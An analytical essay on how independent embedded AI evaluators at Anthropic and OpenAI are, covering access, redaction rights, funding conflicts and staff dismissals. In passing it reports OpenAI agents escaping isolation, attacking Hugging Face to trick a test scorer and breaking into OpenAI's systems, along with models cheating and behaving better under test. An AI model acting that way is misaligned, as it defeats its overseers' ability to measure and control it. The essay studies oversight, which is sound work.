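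These are good reasons to vary the depth of tests, but weaker reasons to let the developer decide alone. The claim that a model is far from danger will usually rest on the developer's own tests, and an outside test is supposed to check that kind of claim. A company under pressure to launch also has an interest in finding that a short test is enough. The Forum itself says that a review of a developer's whole safety argument works best with enough time for thorough analysis, but it sets no minimum.

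### Whether evaluators can afford to criticise

The worry about access is separate from the worry about fees, and it applies to METR as much as to a commercial evaluator. The argument has three premises:

1. Evaluators need access to developers' models and information to stay relevant.
2. Developers can refuse that access.
3. Criticism may lead them to refuse it.

If all three are true, evaluators have a reason to go easy on developers even when nobody pays them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, discussed this problem after publishing an essay on kinds of outside risk assessment. A commenter compared an evaluator to someone whose sibling tells them everything on the condition that they never tell their parents. The evaluator can keep its access only by staying quiet, and would lose its integrity by doing so.

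Some evaluations require more access from the developer than others. METR needed no help from DeepSeek or Qwen to test their downloadable models, and it can test most commercial models after release. But Charnock and colleagues note that a released product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may prevent evaluators from repeating tests often enough to get a reliable result. Tests done after release are also too late to prevent it. Evaluators cannot test a model before release, or do any work that relies on private reasoning traces or internal incidents, unless the developer gives them access.

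Shlegeris replied that Redwood mostly doesn't have the problem the commenter described. Losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence, because it doesn't depend on them much. This is a good answer to the claim that all evaluators must please developers to survive. It is less helpful for pre-release testing, since an evaluator that developers shut out could still criticise them but could no longer examine their unreleased models. METR is somewhere in between. If a developer cut it off, donors would still pay its staff, but it would lose much of what makes its assessments distinctive.

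Developers can refuse access wherever the law does not require it, but a company that turns away a respected evaluator has less outside support for its safety claims. Evaluators can make refusal more damaging to the company by assuming the worst about anything it keeps secret. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, initially gave Google a poor score on security because Google had disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. If an evaluator instead makes its best guess about what a company has not disclosed, a company with an unusually bad secret benefits from hiding it.

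The third premise has the weakest support. There seems to be no public record of a developer cutting off an evaluator because of a critical report, and METR has continued to work with developers after criticizing them. After METR complained about limited information on o3, OpenAI gave it more on the next major model. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In September, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic.

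Two examples are not enough to show that evaluators can always criticize developers safely. A developer could retaliate by giving an evaluator fewer days for testing or a less useful version of the model, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the cause was retaliation or a busy release schedule. METR's criticisms also did not force either company to cancel a product, and an evaluator might reasonably fear a different response if its findings did force a cancellation.

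### Evidence of incentives and evidence of softening

METR's reports give good evidence that it has an incentive to be lenient. OpenAI could legally block some of METR's conclusions, and METR has acknowledged that free access encourages cordial relations with developers. Neither fact shows that METR has softened a finding. Showing that would require an example of a conclusion that an evaluator weakened, delayed or left out because it feared the developer's reaction.

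METR's published work for OpenAI contains no such example. METR says the company's reviews did not alter its conclusions, and Sato said the same about the GPT-5 redactions. These statements come from the people whose independence is in question, so they are weaker evidence than an outside check would be. Stronger evidence comes from what METR has published despite its interest in good relations with developers, including its rejection of Anthropic's argument and its account of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 also suggests that evaluators do not always give a developer what it wants.

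An evaluator could also soften a report before there is a draft to review. It might avoid a test likely to embarrass the developer, or choose the milder of two defensible descriptions without consciously thinking about access. Comparing METR's partnership reports with its independent ones would not show whether this happens, because the models differed in capability and METR had different access to them.

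Comparing METR's drafts with the published reports would at least test METR's claim that OpenAI's reviews changed nothing important. This is possible in principle for the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, because METR sent OpenAI a draft five days before publication. But the draft probably contains confidential information that the NDA protects, so METR would need OpenAI's permission to show it to anyone.

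## Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, where it can examine how the company supervises its own AI agents, read incident reports, and question the people who wrote them. A remote test of a finished model does not reveal these things. An embedded evaluator also depends on the developer for more than a remote tester does, including desks and computers. Anthropic was the first developer to try embedding evaluators. In October 2026 it said that METR could publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic's terms for other evaluators are much weaker.

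### The March pilot and METR's reviews

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, but note that it was short and covered a narrow range of activity. One person working for three weeks could not establish how many flaws remained. The pilot was also a weak test of independence, because Anthropic had good reasons of its own to want these flaws found.

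METR and Anthropic are more at odds in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. METR's first review, published in October 2025, covered a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against the people using it. METR published a review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and one on the risks of automated research in May.

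For the March review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report and other materials. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developer intends. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

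The May review was harsher. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

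In both cases METR published two reviews, one of the report it first received and one of a revised version, and advised readers to use the first. This makes it hard for a developer to quietly correct an embarrassing error and be praised for the corrected text. Other evaluators could easily copy the practice. However, the confidence expressed in the March review was based partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That evidence exists only after a release, so neither review could have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

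### Amodei's pledge and the Accenture deal

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators whether or not other companies did the same, and said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

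Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That averages $200 million a year from each company, nearly three times the total commitments that METR announced in August.

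Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, in addition to those investments, which are not a fee. It cited the "importance and urgency of this work" as the reason and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own funding.

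Accenture had a second financial tie to Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies adopt Claude (Anthropic, 2025). About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

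Accenture therefore earns money when businesses adopt the models it is supposed to evaluate. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales even if Anthropic never complained. Arthur Andersen had a related conflict when it sold consulting to Enron, but its income did not depend on persuading other companies to buy Enron's products.

Anthropic argues that Accenture is a good choice because it knows how businesses use AI. This expertise is useful, and a safety nonprofit may well lack it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's fee, but it would still benefit from companies buying AI.

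### The evaluators' own conditions

Also on 18 September, the evaluators' industry group published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. A developer should not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
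- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Developers may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and within a time limit.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that they can expect to continue after an unflattering report.
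- Their access should match that of highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Accenture's business group seems to breach the first condition, although the letter does not define "significant". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also points out the conflict. The direct fee is less clearly a breach, because the Forum objects to payment only when it depends on results. But an evaluator paid from the developer's own budget has little assurance that the money will continue after a bad report. Anthropic's appeal to urgency explains why it pays Accenture itself, but not why the first evaluator had to be a business partner.

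The signatories have interests too. They include the heads of Transluce and Vals AI and staff of METR and SecureBio, all of whom signed in a personal capacity. A rule against other business with developers would exclude a large competitor from their field. The rule is still sensible, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposed a similar one on accounting firms.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members meet their own standard. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. His focus on appearances is fair, since outside evaluation is supposed to persuade people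 who distrust the developer. But mapping connections gives a former job and a current donor similar weight, and cannot show that either changed a finding.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, more specifically. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. The letter's condition on retaliation only partly prevents this use of leverage, since a developer can stop inviting an evaluator.

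### Negotiations over editorial control

On 5 October, weeks after the promise of publication without editorial control, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the two sides had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

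Both measures would reduce leaks, but they would also make evaluators somewhat less independent. Staff may be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague is watching. An evaluator who can work inside only one developer also has more to lose if that developer ends the arrangement, and the few qualified organisations would have to divide the companies between them.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one source. Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models operated and the two sides built a working relationship.

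This reply partly confirms the report, because a right to approve includes the right to refuse. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and any on the evaluators' side would have had a reason to pressure the companies publicly. But Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. Developers already use such language with some evaluators.

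Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

### What METR can see and publish

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Its solution is to show that information to evaluators, who can then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

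Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or technical details of the models' architecture. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after an internal review, when the evaluation really needs them.

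The Forum's letter would allow only the first of these exclusions. The exclusion for legal privilege could matter a lot after a serious incident, because a company's lawyers often run the internal investigation and may keep its findings from outsiders. The exclusion of architecture seems less harmful as long as Anthropic grants METR's requests for exceptions, but Anthropic decides whether to grant them.

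METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what it removed.

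These terms are much better than those METR had in its tests for OpenAI, which could legally block some conclusions. They also go further than the terms of METR's September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which was unpaid and in which Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

How much the terms protect METR depends on what the redaction categories cover. Another of Reuters' sources said that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments. For example, if METR found that a training method had made a model deceptive, Anthropic might call the method a trade secret. METR could complain publicly, so readers would know that something was missing, but no outside arbiter would decide who was right.

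Anthropic also requires the team to work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This makes leaks less likely, particularly to other developers that METR tests. It also makes it harder for the six team members to ask their METR colleagues whether they are being too generous to Anthropic, whose office they share. METR could limit the team's familiarity with Anthropic by rotating its members, as American accounting firms must do with the partners in charge of an audit.

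Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs adds that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Adding more evaluators quickly would be hard, because the six already make up more than 12% of METR's full-time staff.

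### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
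| 3 | Comparable to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, which is in the first, has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Once SecureBio finishes, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

Accenture's access and publication rights are less clear. In September Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, and named Accenture as the first of them. In October it said that every partnership except METR's was at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture is also new to evaluating Anthropic's models, so Anthropic probably has to approve Accenture's reports for now.

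Anthropic starts new evaluators on stricter terms because it needs to check whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This justifies limiting what a new evaluator can see, but it is a weaker argument for controlling what the evaluator concludes, since Anthropic could protect its secrets with the same narrow redactions it uses for METR.

The tiers also give evaluators a reason to please Anthropic. Anthropic decides whether an organisation moves from the first tier to the second, and it does so after reading the organisation's first report. Published promotion criteria that cover only security and competence would make it harder for Anthropic to hold back a critic without explaining why.

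### Six questions for METR and Accenture

The six questions about independence produce quite different answers for the two evaluators.

| Question | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | METR, from its own funds, though Anthropic supplies offices, computers and access to models | Anthropic, which also runs a joint business group with Accenture |
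| What can it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with three exclusions | Less than METR, at least for now |
| Who controls methods and conclusions? | METR | Not settled publicly, but Anthropic can comment on new evaluators' reports |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to redactions | Probably Anthropic |
| What must happen after a bad finding? | No known obligation | No known obligation |

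METR refuses money from AI companies, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say that its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff compromise it. They also object that METR and Anthropic have roots in the same AI safety movement, which refusing the money does not address. People from that movement might trust a company too much because they think it shares their aims, or they might be especially alarmed by its failures. METR's reviews of the risk reports suggest the second, or at least show that METR will criticise Anthropic's evidence in public.

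Accenture has no comparable record. It is large enough to lose Anthropic's fee without going out of business, which gives it some independence. But its evaluators work for a firm with a large team selling services built on Claude, and the known terms do not separate the two groups. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" because evaluators are useful only if people trust what they report. Publishing the contract would be a good way for Accenture to show how it protects both.

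Anthropic selected both evaluators, and no known term prevents it from replacing them. It made its September commitment voluntarily, although it later signed the White House Accord, which also calls for outside evaluators. METR's best protection is probably that dismissing it would embarrass Anthropic.

The known terms also do not require Anthropic to act on a finding. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer make a senior employee formally accountable for responding, and publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts. They want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and, if that fails, the most serious to go to a government body. The Forum also wants evaluators to have direct contact with boards. Press accounts of the October agreement mention no route to the board, another oversight body or the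 government, so METR's main power is to tell the public what it thinks.

METR's embedded team seems to have published no report as of early December 2026, about seven weeks after the announcement. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, which would make the first one due in mid-January 2027, so the lack of a report is not a sign that Anthropic is blocking anything. If METR wanted to publish and could not, it would be free to complain about the redactions.

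Accenture does not appear to have published a report either. If it continued not to publish, the reason would be harder to interpret, because an evaluator that needs approval to publish may have found nothing wrong, or may have found something that Anthropic did not approve for publication.

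## OpenAI's outside investigations and assessments

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation during a test of hacking skills found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. In September it promised outside evaluators far more access than METR and Redwood had received, but the agreements it announced in November covered only part of what it had promised.

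### Six days on site

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the plan was for a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI then invited the team back for two more days in early August and two in mid-August.

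The extra days gave the team many more transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote. On the first two visits the team had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The team reviewed about 1,300 different transcripts in all, so a report written after two days would have drawn on less than a quarter of them. METR praised OpenAI for sharing the data, but the extension depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

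Six days was a short time for this work, as METR thinks a full investigation of this kind of incident could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. The team instead worked on seven questions, agreed with OpenAI on 29 July, about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. METR could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had dealt with the cause.

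METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days, equal to about 3% of the total contributions it reported for 2024.

The team could not run its own experiments on the model mainly responsible for the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data, and it spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

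Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and checked what it could by hand. These agents made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which could make the published account too charitable.

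GPT-5.6 Sol had itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis, but said it might not have detected one. Using a different company's model for part of the work would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

### OpenAI's right to redact

METR and Redwood were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

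METR marked these changes in the text and stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but they must trust METR that the gaps do not matter.

METR also made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to other feedback from OpenAI. In its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that OpenAI's review had not affected the tone. In a footnote to the new report, METR writes that it knew a report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

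This is the clearest evidence so far that dependence on access can influence what an evaluator publishes. METR may have acted only in the public interest, since the public would lose if developers stopped inviting investigators. METR deserves credit for disclosing that worry, but an outsider cannot tell how the report would have read without it.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

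OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond this. These statements do not identify the information or the further misconduct.

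Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

Korbak does not believe this was the real reason. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he attributes the decision to his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang alleges more broadly that any employee who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

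The public evidence, which consists of the researchers' memories of private conversations and a general statement from OpenAI, does not establish that the company punished anyone for helping an evaluator. Both accounts could be partly true, because talking to METR could have been Korbak's job while a particular disclosure broke the rules. Balesni has invited OpenAI to send the three researchers its specific concerns in writing.

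The dismissals could make evaluation harder even if OpenAI was justified. An evaluator inside a company depends on employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. Employees who don't know which conversations might get them fired will probably say less. A written rule on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both them and the company's secrets.

Balesni and Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators. It included METR in its November programme, but with a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

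### Altman's pledge and the four agreements

Sam Altman made his pledge on 12 September, the same day as Dario Amodei. He said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

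ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, which it had signed in September. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord but falls short of the pledge.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
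|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect it | What happens inside models during training | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, plus a test of its monitoring | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Not reported | Six weeks from early December |
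| Payment or credits | Not reported | Not reported | METR's standing policy is to take no fee but accept free credits | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Contact with OpenAI staff | Pre-approved employees | Works with OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience | Not reported | Not among the terms Transluce lists |
| Publication | Two reports, subject to redactions | Some findings as work progresses | Not reported | One report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

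Apollo Research has the most ambitious brief. It says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI will provide selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records for the first stage.

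Apollo has useful experience because it has already worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent this behaviour, but it may also be judging methods it helped to study. It also sells software for monitoring AI agents, so a finding that OpenAI's monitoring is weak could help Apollo's business. Apollo should state in its report whether OpenAI is a customer.

OpenAI's plans with METR were still tentative. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that it and METR "intend" to conduct two assessments and have "preliminarily agreed" on the one about monitoring. The other concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR would choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI had agreed to. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed in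 October. METR had said that investigators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Transluce published the most detailed terms. It will use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. It will also see selected alignment tests, many past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which should make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing for OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

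Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is hardly an independent evaluator in this arrangement. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix problems, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its autonomy, but the possibility of such a large sale would create a much greater conflict of interest than an ordinary fee. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an outside check on the company.

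### What Apollo can publish from conversations

Apollo cannot publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days during a training run. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish the finding if it found one. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

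The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a formal statement makes the company accountable if the information is false. But OpenAI also learns from a request for an attestation that somebody has talked. If only a few approved employees knew about the monitoring gap, OpenAI could probably work out who it was. Whatever the real reason for the October dismissals, they make that risk harder for an employee to ignore.

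Apollo could reduce the danger by checking records before it asks OpenAI for a statement, and by asking about several topics at once. A better rule would let it publish information that two employees separately confirmed, without naming them, if it gave OpenAI a chance to reply.

### Whether OpenAI has a veto

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the "final say" on much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI is contesting the suit, so the claim is worth comparing with the terms the evaluators have published.

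The claim is largely right about access. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond the agreed material. According to Mother Jones, Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce staff who work on site also need OpenAI's approval. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate grounds, but a company could interpret them broadly to exclude a known critic.

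OpenAI does not have a general veto over Apollo's or Transluce's conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. These terms are better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could remove almost anything that was not already public.

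Even without a veto over an evaluator's conclusions, OpenAI could make them unpersuasive by removing the evidence for them. Transluce's redaction clause covers "other non-public information" as well as intellectual property, and nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce acknowledges that the clause could prevent it from sharing its full evidence.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce may test such a model and find that it behaves dangerously, but its public report can cover only released models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR described that model's behaviour in August, but Transluce could not publish similar results under its November terms. A company can have good commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model secret,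 but embedded evaluation is most useful for models that outsiders cannot test themselves.

Transluce can raise disputes over access or redactions with OpenAI's executives and then with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly if the ordinary route fails. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including any about internal models.

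This is a clear advantage over Anthropic's agreement with METR, which has no known route to the board. Like the rule in the raloxifene trial that sent rejected advice to an ethics board, it prevents OpenAI's managers from keeping a bad finding to themselves. But unlike the ethics board, which was separate from the sponsor, this committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce's published terms do not require the committee to act.

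### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The critics' main complaint is that these evaluators mostly cannot find out things they did not know to ask about, as employees usually can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees matter because they "help you find your blind spots".

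OpenAI's approved list limits even Apollo's access to employees. An employee who is not on the list can approach the evaluators, but OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not yet approved. That helps if Apollo already knows whom it wants to interview, but it does little for an employee who wants to share bad news without managers knowing.

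Von Arx also pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where its staff message each other. Formal documents tend to record what a company decided, while messages may show who objected and which problems people noticed. OpenAI has reasons to withhold some messages, since they can contain personal information and product plans, but it could let evaluators search the channels of the teams they are assessing, with sensitive conversations removed.

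The narrow scopes could also leave out important problems. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest training run, so it would miss similar misbehaviour in a smaller one. However, a narrow scope lets a small team examine a few claims properly instead of skimming hundreds. Apollo's four questions, for example, are probably enough work for six people over four months.

OpenAI answered that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators and to share what it learns so that the industry can develop good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was already giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

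OpenAI could draw on existing guidance, although the industry had no agreed standard. The AI Evaluator Forum had published an open letter on embedding evaluators in September and a more general standard, AEF-1, before that. Charnock and colleagues had also published detailed recommendations in September, calling for continuous assessments that covered the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment. The November programme covers alignment well and monitoring to some extent, but none of the four scopes explicitly includes security controls and permissions. This gap is surprising because agents had recently broken into another company.

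OpenAI promised employee-like access and then offered less. The lack of a standard also does not explain this, because Anthropic had given METR roughly employee-like access a month earlier without a standard. A gradual start may be prudent, especially with four organisations at once, but Altman's pledge as reported did not describe one.

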